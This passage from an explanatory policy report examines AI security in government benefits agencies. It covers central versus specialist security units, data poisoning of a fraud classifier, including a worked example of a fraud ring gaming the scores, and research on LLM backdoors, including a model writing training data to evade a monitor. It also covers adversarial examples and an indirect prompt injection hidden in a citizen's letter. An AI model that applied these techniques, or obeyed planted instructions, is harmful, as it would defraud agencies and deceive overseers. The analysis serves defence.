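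Banerjee and Aarne read the plan as covering only the infrastructure sectors that use AI, and they would widen it. They would add the companies that make advanced models and those that run data centres, alongside NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government would share what it knows about attackers and their current operations, and companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. Their list of members includes no benefits agency, so civilian agencies would presumably depend on CISA to pass warnings on.

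Companies also worry about antitrust law, because competitors can get into legal trouble for exchanging sensitive information. Existing protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, so Banerjee and Aarne want the department to create an explicit safe harbour. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that when the department recently set up a new council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, it left out the liability protection that participants had valued most in the old one.

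### What experts rank highest

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI as the most important priority, followed by information sharing and then frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do. They ranked an open library of trusted tools and guidance as the most cost-effective, followed by specifications for high-quality red teaming and plans for responding to incidents. Information sharing ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness.

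Most of these priorities favour a central unit over separate ones. A government needs only one library of tools and one specification for red teams, and sharing warnings takes more than one participant. The framework for agents is partly an exception, because it extends the access control that general security offices already practise.

Some of the rankings deserve caution. Three of the paper's twelve writers work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The writers disclose this in detail, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Even so, the high ranking for red-teaming specifications is weaker evidence than the ranking for a free library, because Irregular has less to gain from the library. The priorities concern the AI field as a whole, and most don't depend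 on which office in an agency does the work.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

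The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and the control of models and accountability for them. The first and third subjects could include attacks on agencies' own models, but the task force is a temporary coordinating body and has no announced role in testing those models.

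CISA is missing from the public plans for the White House's AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The criticism seems fair, because CISA already has working relationships with those operators and with civilian agencies. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that had proposed making CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry. CISA may still be involved less visibly, and it has a part in other AI projects. But its absence from the plans suggests that a government can create a central AI body without including the office best placed to carry that body's advice to civilian agencies.

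### Central bodies in other countries

In Ireland and Australia, general cybersecurity bodies do part of what a shared unit would do. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote the AI risk assessment for public bodies discussed earlier, and expects each body to manage its own risks. In December 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, published principles with NSA and CISA for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Such publications give many organisations the same advice at little cost to each. Testing another agency's model takes more staff and much closer access, and neither publication is an example of such testing.

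### Cost and dependence on one funder

A small agency with two AI systems can't justify a team of specialists and probably couldn't keep them interested. Supporters of specialist units say small agencies should share one. US state and local governments have long done this for ordinary cybersecurity. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security designated a shared centre as these governments' main source of round-the-clock monitoring and threat intelligence, according to a letter from Senate Democrats.

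That centre has since lost its federal funding, although the non-profit that runs it says it will continue (CIS's *'It's not over'* (2026)). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA has lost more than a thousand staff, including many key experts in areas such as AI security, though Andersen insisted that it was ready for its new AI duties. A central unit gives every agency access to scarce experts, but a single budget decision can end that access for all of them. Teams in several agencies would cost more but be harder to lose all at once. A legal safeguard like the one for NSA's centre would help, though it protects the unit's existence and not its budget.

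### Duplication

The US government has already created or planned several bodies with overlapping subjects. One is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber threat information that the Treasury manages, according to CyberScoop. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle uses advanced AI to find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure. It mostly uses AI for defence, but a flaw in software that runs models could concern both Gold Eagle and an AI security unit.

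| Body | Who leads it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center, now Super Intelligence Security Center | NSA | Guidance for national security systems and military suppliers |
| TRAINS Taskforce | A centre within NIST | Joint research and testing of AI models |
| AI information-sharing centre (still a draft plan in February 2026) | Department of Homeland Security | Warnings about AI-related cyber threats |
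| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department | Finding and fixing software flaws with the help of AI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence and chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Coordination with companies, infrastructure operators and civil society |

An agency that finds a model suspicious might not know which of these bodies to call. Supporters can answer that NSA created its centre by consolidating existing work, and that a government could do the same across agencies. This is a good answer only if the new unit absorbs some of the older ones. The table suggests that governments find it easier to create a new body than to merge existing ones.

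### Distance from the systems

A central tester may know a lot about backdoors but little about benefit claims. If a benefits classifier gives low scores to claims from one town, the tester can't tell whether the cause is data poisoning, a real local pattern or a closed factory. The tester may also need claimants' records, which the agency may have good legal reasons not to share.

Supporters reply that the central team can work inside the agency, on its computers, with an investigator on hand. That would solve much of the problem for a single test. It's less practical for a model that the agency retrains every month, because the central team would have to keep coming back. The agency would then need either to have its own staff learn the routine tests or to have at least one specialist of its own.

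### Responsibility after a failure

Suppose the central unit tests the classifier, finds nothing wrong and leaves, and six months later the agency discovers the backdoor. The agency can point to the clean test, while the unit can say that it only gave advice and that the agency has since retrained the model. For a high-impact system in the United States, two officials already sign off on risk, so the unit would be a third party to the dispute over who was responsible.

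The usual reply is that the agency stays responsible and the central unit answers only for the quality of its test. The unit would have to report which version of the model it tested, for which attacks, and what the test could have missed. S. 4615 similarly specifies that participation in its pilot is not a certification or an endorsement. This works in principle, but an authorising official who can't judge the test will still be tempted to treat it as a certificate. An agency with some expertise of its own is less likely to make that mistake.

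Shared responsibility has already caused some confusion. An industry source told Axios that after the cuts at CISA, companies found it harder to know whom to give threat intelligence to (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that a 2026 executive order makes CISA, the Treasury and NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models, and asked who would be in charge. A central unit would reduce this confusion if the other bodies gave up the duties it took on, but would otherwise add to it.

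### Predictions and a direct test

Supporters of a specialist unit expect some attacks to succeed despite sound ordinary security, which would count against relying on the general office. They also expect specialists to find problems that the general office missed in the same models. Their case would be weak if such attacks proved very rare, or if specialists did little better than trained generalists.

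A government could test the second point by training a few dozen fraud classifiers, planting backdoors in half of them, and asking a general security office and a specialist team to identify the compromised ones. The general office would have NIST's guidance and a few weeks of training. If both did badly, the case for specialists would have to rest on attention and accountability, and the agency would do better to spend its money on limiting what a bad model can do.

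A unit shared by many agencies will save a great deal of repeated work if testers keep finding the same flaws in products that those agencies buy. But if most flaws come from each agency's own data and procedures, few of the shared unit's warnings will apply to more than one agency, and large agencies will need their own specialists.

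## Data poisoning: whether corrupted training data needs specialist defence

The two sides disagree first about whether attacks on models are fundamentally different from other attacks. If they aren't, a general security office can handle them with access limits, patches and logs. Data poisoning is a good test of this, because an attacker can sometimes corrupt a model's training data without breaking into anything.

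### How poison gets into a model

An attacker needs a way to add to or change the training data. Claimants, caseworkers and contractors can all do this to the fraud classifier's data, and so can an intruder using a staff account. If a system learns from its conversations with the public, as Microsoft's Tay chatbot did in 2016, every user can add to its training data. A supplier's model can also be poisoned before the agency receives it.

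The attacker's position determines what they can change. A claimant controls only the claim and a corrupt caseworker only the label, but a contractor with a full copy of the training data can alter both.

The agency's own training program handles a poisoned record like any other, so an attacker can change the model without access to its weights. If someone later deletes the poisoned records, the model keeps what it learned from them until the agency retrains it.

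Corrupted training data may take effect long after someone alters it. A false label added in March might have no effect until the agency trains a model in April, and a backdoor can stay inactive for years until somebody submits the trigger. By then the agency may have deleted the logs that would show who made the change.

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think performance monitoring can catch it fairly easily. A fraud ring has more to gain from a targeted attack, which makes the model approve the ring's kind of claim and treat all others as before. A backdoor would make the model approve any claim that contains the ring's trigger, such as an odd phrase.

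### The attacker's problem in mathematical form

Researchers usually write poisoning as two problems, one inside the other:

Attacker: choose P, with at most k records, to maximise A(w(P)).

Training: w(P) is the w that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x; w), y), summed over every record (x, y) in D ∪ P.

D is the clean data and P is the set of poisoned records, so the model trains on D ∪ P. The attacker can add at most k records. In each record, x is the input (here, a claim) and y is its label. The model's weights are w, its output for claim x is f(x; w), and ℓ measures how far that output is from the label. Training finds the weights with the smallest total error, and w(P) denotes the weights it finds when the data includes P.

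A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. For sabotage, A could be the model's error rate on ordinary claims. For a targeted attack by a fraud ring, A would be the share of the ring's own fraudulent claims that get through. For a backdoor, A would be the share of claims with the trigger that get through, minus a penalty for any change in how the model treats other claims, since such a change might reveal the attack.

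The attacker can't calculate A exactly without training a model on each possible P, and an outsider doesn't have D. Attackers usually guess, or test attacks on a model of their own. Access control makes their job harder by reducing k and stopping outsiders from choosing y. It doesn't help with the second line, because there the agency's own program is working as designed.

### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency receives 20,000 claims a month and retrains its fraud classifier monthly on the past year's 240,000 claims. The model sorts similar claims into groups and scores each group by the share of its past claims that caseworkers found fraudulent. (For the usual measures of error, this score minimises ℓ.) Caseworkers investigate every claim that scores 10% or more. The agency pays the others without checking them and records them as honest.

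One group consists of claims from people who pay their rent in cash and had someone else fill in the form. The agency gets 100 of these a year, and 30 turn out to be fraudulent, so the group's score is 30%.

A fraud ring wants to bring that score below 10%. It sets up a free advice service and fills in forms for 30 people a month who pay rent in cash and are entitled to the benefit. Caseworkers investigate these claims, because the group still scores above the threshold, and correctly record them as honest. If the other claims keep arriving at the same rate, the score changes like this:

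| Months since the ring began | Honest claims the ring has added | Claims in the group over the past year | Fraudulent claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 60 | 160 | 30 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 120 | 220 | 30 | 13.6% |
| 6 | 180 | 280 | 30 | 10.7% |
| 7 | 210 | 310 | 30 | 9.7% |

After seven months the model stops flagging the group. By then the ring has filed 210 claims, which make up less than 0.1% of the training data. All of them were honest, and the ring has not stolen any passwords. It can now start filing fraudulent claims of the same kind.

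The agency's accuracy test won't reveal the attack. Suppose the agency holds back one claim in ten for testing, which gives it 24,000 claims, 480 of them fraudulent. About 31 of the 24,000 come from the poisoned group, and three of those are fraudulent. A model trained without the ring's claims would flag all 31 and classify three correctly, while the poisoned model flags none and classifies 28 correctly. If the unpoisoned model classified 22,800 test claims correctly, the poisoned one classifies 22,825 correctly, and accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.1%.

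Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts a false alarm and a missed fraud as equally bad. The share of fraud the model catches is a better measure, but the poisoning barely changes it either. If the unpoisoned model caught 336 of the 480 fraudulent claims, the poisoned one catches 333, a fall from 70.0% to 69.4%. Chance alone would produce bigger differences from month to month.

The damage then grows without further effort from the ring, because the frauds each model misses are labelled legitimate in the next model's training data. The correct fraud labels drop out of the data after a year. Unless someone discovers a fraud in another way, the group's score reaches zero within a year.

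A real classifier has many overlapping groups, and the ring wouldn't know exactly where they begin and end. The ring would probably need more claims than this, or help from someone inside the agency.

### How many poisoned records an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. By that measure the largest models looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as they would be in normal development.

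The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the trained model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

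The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught an 8-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama family to obey harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

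Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and subtler ones may require more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early survives developers' later safety training. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Other experiments suggest that larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from smaller amounts of poisoned data.

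But the number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always constant across dataset sizes. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that made models speak more favourably of Catholicism whenever a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Its success depended on the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

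In the experiment closest to an agency's situation, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that AI companies use to block dangerous requests (*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*). They trained classifiers on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 labelled requests and added as many as 32 poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with a trigger and a false "harmless" label. Thirty-two were enough to make the backdoor work almost every time at all three dataset sizes.

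In some versions of the experiment, the poisoned classifiers also became easier to fool in other ways, which testers might have noticed. In others, this side effect was small enough that Bowers and colleagues think an insider could probably get the poisoned classifier deployed. They suggest that companies restrict access to the training data, which is a job for a general security office. They left automated checks of the dataset to future work, so their results don't show how many poisoned examples such checks would find.

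### When clean data makes poison stronger

Diluting poisoned training data with clean data may not protect an agency. Dilution made little difference in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which it made the poisoning's effect much stronger.

One experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers trained it further on a dataset that included 500 poisoned pictures, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The dataset also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens.

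When they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and repeated the training, that figure rose to 60.5%. The network still labelled at most 0.3% of the pictures without the patch as sevens. More data alone can't explain the rise, because adding 9,000 clean pictures of the other digits lowered the figure to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

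Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so either could account for the German influence. Training tends to link the influence to the task, which is more prominent and needs a smaller change to the weights. The model then shows no German influence in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the influence, so they rule out the task and leave the name as the explanation.

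Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that passes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger than a. With their illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

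Something similar could happen when an agency combines data from several sources. A corrupt contractor might supply one region's past claims, with all the poisoned ones carrying that region's code. A tester who trained a trial model on the contractor's file might find nothing wrong. If the agency then merged the file with clean claims from other regions, the regional code would become the trigger. Nobody has tried this with real claims, but it follows the structure of the experiments.

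The result is limited because, apart from the digit network, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and they constructed the poison themselves. Their regression model also doesn't explain why, in some runs, enough poison worked without any clean data. Removing the users' names from all the examples ended the effect in every German experiment where they tried it, which suggests a possible defence. An agency could likewise remove features that only identify a source. Someone who understands the fraud model would have to judge whether a regional code is one of those features or whether the model needs it.

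### Data that passes inspection

The agency could also screen each record for signs of tampering. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of defence at Anthropic. The researchers told a version of the company's Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model behave badly, while getting past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor without limit, and it eventually succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

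The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided, and such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. A fraud ring wouldn't normally have the agency's screening tool to practise on, but it might if the agency used a product anyone could buy. That is a reason for agencies to be careful about relying on a single well-known scanner.

Filtering can also work poorly when nobody is attacking. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe attempts at Google DeepMind to remove unwanted behaviours from a model by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible. These attempts often worked surprisingly poorly. For two of the behaviours, they found small sets of prompts where deleting them didn't help, but replacing the answers with another model's did. They still don't know which features of the data carry the behaviour.

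These two studies are about language models that learn from long passages of text. A table of benefit claims has much less room for hidden meaning, and a caseworker can check a claim against the facts. The results therefore matter most for agencies that fine-tune a language model on letters or reports, and less for the fraud classifier.

### What applies to an agency's own data

Few agencies train a language model from scratch, so the result about 250 documents mainly concerns their suppliers. The fine-tuning results apply more directly to agencies. An agency that adapts a language model to sort citizens' letters might use a few thousand labelled examples, and Bowers and colleagues used datasets of about that size.

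In nearly all these experiments, the researchers wrote both the poisoned inputs and their labels or answers. A corrupt caseworker or contractor could do the same, but a claimant couldn't. Clarke and colleagues point out that when poisoned examples have correct labels, a model can learn from their natural features and ignore the trigger. A ring that put a secret phrase into ordinary honest claims as a trigger would have this problem. That's why the ring in the worked example chose a group that the model already treated as suspect, where a correct label would teach it something new.

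None of these experiments used a fraud classifier that learns from tables of claims, so an agency shouldn't assume that 32 poisoned records would be enough, or that fewer would be safe. A large dataset seems to be weak protection in itself. In the worked example, the ring needs just over 200 claims because its group contains 100. If the agency received ten times as many claims of other kinds, the ring would still need just over 200. If the group itself were ten times larger, the ring would need just over 2,000. In this example, clean data helps only if it falls in the group under attack, so the choice of which clean records to count may partly determine whether poisoning appears to depend on the number of poisoned records or their percentage.

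### The May 2025 guidance

The main official advice on protecting training data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency's AI Security Center wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It isn't binding, but CISA encouraged federal agencies and others to review it in the accompanying announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

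Much of the guidance deals with data from the public web, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown in 2023 was cheap to poison. Some datasets are lists of links, so an attacker could buy expired web addresses on the list and put new content there. According to the NSA, an attacker could often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for $1,000, and in some cases for $60. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. An agency that trains only on its own claims avoids these attacks, unless it starts from a model that someone else trained on web data.

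For an agency's own data, the most useful advice is to keep records of where the data came from. The NSA and its partners recommend a provenance database, where each entry lists a record's origin and later changes. Staff can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones. The data's owner signs the original with a cryptographic key, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. Checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed, protect approved datasets. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agency should stop the run and audit the data.

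A general security office already uses these methods for software and financial records. They would work well against a corrupt caseworker or an intruder who changed old labels, because the office could see which account made each change and when. They would not keep out the ring's 210 claims, which arrived through the proper channel with correct labels, so their checksums would match and their signatures would be valid.

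After someone exposed the ring, the agency could still use the provenance database to find every claim that came through the fake advice service, remove them all and retrain. This is much safer than trying to repair the poisoned model. In *Ghost Hunt*, an informal test in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by altering the models' internal activity. The method worked better when they used the trigger to aim it, but a real defender wouldn't know the trigger.

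The other defences in the guidance need more knowledge of machine learning. NSA and its partners advise agencies to run anomaly detection before training and to remove suspicious records. But fraud is unusual too. It makes up 2% of claims in the worked example, and a program that deleted the strangest 2% might remove many of the cases the model most needs to learn from. It might also miss the ring's claims, because each is a normal claim from an eligible person.

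They also recommend ensembles, which are sets of models that vote, so that if poison affects only some of the models, the rest can outvote them. Whether this works depends on how the agency divides the data. If it splits the claims at random among five models, each gets about 42 of the ring's claims and 20 others from the group, six of them fraudulent. All five models give the group the same 9.7%. If each model instead learns from a different region, and the ring works in only one, the other four will still flag its claims.

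NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data, so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" the bad examples. They say this works if the poisoned examples are few, and that an agency can create the extra data by making slightly altered copies of what it has. But Clarke and colleagues, publishing 18 months later, cite one earlier experiment in which clean data nearly eliminated the poison's effect and another in which it made no difference. Copying is especially doubtful for the fraud classifier, because unless the agency knows which claims are poisoned, it will copy those too and the group's score won't change.

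| Defence | Effect on the ring's honest claims | Effect on a caseworker who changes labels | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | None | Restricts the caseworker to assigned claims | General security office |
| Checksums | None | Reveal changes to an approved file | General security office |
| Digital signatures | None | Identify who made each change | General security office |
| Provenance database | Helps the agency remove the claims after someone exposes the ring | Shows what changed and when | General security office, with the system owner |
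| Anomaly detection | Works only if it compares groups of claims over time | May show that the caseworker's decisions differ from colleagues' | Someone with machine-learning skill |
| Ensembles | Depend on how the agency divides the data | Depend on how the agency divides the data | Someone with machine-learning skill |
| Adding clean data | Little or none if the agency only copies existing claims | Uncertain | Someone with machine-learning skill |

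The general office's view holds up well for insiders and intruders, because existing controls limit what these attackers can change and help the agency trace them afterwards. The ring is a clear exception. It succeeds even when every password is secure and every permission is correct, as supporters of a specialist unit predict some attacks will. The example shows only that such an attack is possible, not how often an agency should expect one.

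NSA and its partners address their ten general practices to system owners and refer them to NIST's existing catalogue of controls for the cybersecurity details, but they don't settle who should do the work. A system owner in a benefits agency is often a programme manager, who would need help with both halves of the table.

### Telling poison from drift

The claims a model processes change over time even without an attacker. Rents rise, people change jobs, and a new law brings in kinds of claimants missing from the training data. Engineers call this data drift, and it gradually makes a model less accurate unless the agency retrains it. A security team that notices a change in scores has to work out whether drift or poisoning caused it.

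According to NSA and its partners, gradual changes probably mean drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones more likely mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. This is a reasonable way to decide which alarms to look at first, but it can mistake drift for an attack or an attack for drift. One of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would happen overnight. A change in benefit rules would change claims just as suddenly.

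An attacker can also work slowly. In the worked example, the group's score takes seven months to fall below the threshold, and the agency's total claims rise by only 0.15%. The group's own claims rise much more sharply, from about eight a month to 38. The ring could hide even that increase by starting with two or three claims a month and building up over a couple of years.

The source of a change in the data is therefore more informative than its speed. A rise in rents affects claims from many unconnected people, whereas the ring's claims all came through one advice service. An analyst could retrain the model without the newest claims from each of the groups whose scores have fallen most, and see whether the old scores return. If they do, the analyst can look for something that links those claims, such as a shared adviser or bank account. This work needs a data scientist with access to the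 training pipeline and a caseworker who knows what an ordinary change looks like, and a network monitoring team would rarely have either.

Random audits can also catch the ring, and most of the work needs no machine learning. Once the ring has switched to fraudulent claims, its group receives about 38 claims a month, of which about 32 are fraudulent. If caseworkers investigate 200 claims a month drawn at random from all 20,000, they have less than a 30% chance of picking any of those 32. If they draw just two claims from the ring's group, they have about a 98% chance of finding a fraud. They could use the data scientist's list of groups with falling scores to choose the group.

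## Manipulated inputs: adversarial examples and prompt injection

Someone who manipulates the input to a model already in use can get a result the same day, with no more access than anyone who files a claim or uploads a letter. A fraud ring that poisons training data has to wait for the agency to retrain its model. A manipulated input is called an adversarial example if the model gives scores or labels. Attacks on language models usually use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the input.

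### How small changes add up

The simplest account of adversarial examples comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it starts with a linear model. Suppose the fraud classifier describes each claim with n numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker may change each feature by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts e from every feature with a negative one. Each feature then adds e times the size of its weight, so the whole score rises by

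e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m

where m is the mean absolute weight. With 1,000 features, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and e of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. A fraudster would reverse every change and lower the score by 1.0.

Logistic regression, a common kind of classifier, turns such a score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A claim with a 20% probability of fraud has a score of about −1.39. Lowering the score by 1.0 gives −2.39, or a probability of 8.4%. If caseworkers investigate claims at 10% and above, as in the poisoning example, the agency pays this claim without checking it, even though no feature has changed by more than 0.01.

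Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.03. A model can therefore cope well with messy data and still be easy to attack. The same attack has less effect on a model with fewer features, and with ten it moves the score by just 0.01. An image has a value for every pixel, so an attacker can change many more values in it than in a form with 40 boxes.

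Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" moves every input by e in whichever direction increases the model's error:

x′ = x + e × sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's error on input x, and ∇ₓJ lists how fast that error changes as each part of the input changes. In a test on pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and e set to 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read them easily.

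The evidence for the attack is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so about a third of the images were still classified correctly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the theory's main assumption. The theory's arithmetic is exact for a linear fraud model but only a rough guide for a face recognition network.

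### Attackers who can't see the weights

The method needs the model's weights, which a claimant doesn't have. But an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and build adversarial examples for it, which may also work on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether examples transfer in this way between two digit-recognition networks, one of them trained to resist attack. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the examples built for the ordinary one, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those built for the resistant one.

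An attacker can also query the target model. If the model is linear with 1,000 features and the attacker can see its exact scores, they can submit one claim, change one feature at a time, and work out every weight from 1,001 queries. A claimant who learns only whether the agency investigated gets far less information from each query, and must file a real claim under a name each time. An agency can make this attack much harder by using ordinary access controls to hide scores and limit queries.

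Physical objects are harder to manipulate than files. The light, the angle and the camera all alter the image after the attacker has finished, so a change of 0.01 per pixel would probably disappear. The attacker needs a pattern that works on average across many conditions, and usually has to make larger changes to a smaller area. In the linear example, moving only 50 of the 1,000 features by 0.2 each also shifts the score by 1.0 if their weights are average, but a person may notice changes that large.

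### Faces, scanned forms and fraud scores

A face recognition system converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares that list with a stored one. An attacker may want to avoid a match or to match somebody else. If the agency accepts uploaded photographs for an online identity check, the attacker controls every pixel, much as in the digit experiments. At a staffed counter, the attacker might need to wear oddly patterned glasses, which the clerk can ask them to take off. The agency can therefore prevent the easiest version of the attack by taking the photograph itself.

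Documents that citizens scan themselves have the same weakness. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. A form reader that confused the two digits could change the amount of a payment. A modern document system is very different from that model and would need its own test, but the agency can still limit the damage by checking large amounts against another record, such as a landlord's statement.

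Fraud scoring is different because a claim has fewer features and many of them are facts, such as date of birth, that a claimant can't change by 0.01. But a fraudster can make big changes to a few features, perhaps by paying rent through a bank instead of in cash and by not naming an adviser. If each of those features has a weight of 0.5 and drops from 1 to 0, the score falls by 1.0 and the claim looks normal.

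A data scientist can test for this weakness without attacking the system. They list the features that claimants can change without giving evidence, then calculate how far changing those features could lower each suspicious claim's score. If the score could fall below the threshold, caseworkers should check the facts behind those features before relying on it.

Developers can also train a model on adversarial examples. This cut the digit network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. But Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with the same kind of attack they used in training, and a real attacker could choose another. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so an agency can't rely on low confidence to flag mistakes. Someone has to keep testing the model with new attacks to find out how well the training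 worked.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection needs no mathematics on the attacker's part. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far. When a caseworker asks an assistant about a letter, the software joins the developer's instructions, the caseworker's question and the letter into one sequence, and the model calculates

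P(next token | instructions, question, letter)

Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give the developers' instructions priority. The model processes the markers as tokens, like the rest of the input, and the training makes it less likely to obey a sentence in the letter but doesn't rule it out.

In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. A citizen who does this to an agency's public chatbot can usually reach only what the chatbot offers to the public. An indirect injection is planted in a document such as a letter. It is more serious for an agency because the model may read it while working for a caseworker, with that caseworker's access to records.

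Suppose a citizen uploads a letter reporting a change of address. The letter also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the agency's assistant to mark the case as urgent. The upload software extracts all the text, so the hidden instruction now looks like any other line. A caseworker then asks the assistant to summarise the letter and update the address. The model's output includes the address change and also a command to set the case to urgent. The record system confirms that the assistant's account is allowed to change a case's priority and makes the change. The caseworker sees an accurate summary of the address change, with no sign of the hidden instruction.

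Every component except the model has worked correctly. An urgent flag does little harm, but a request to copy another citizen's file into the reply could work the same way. An attack using EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot, also starts with text from an outsider.

### Is it like SQL injection?

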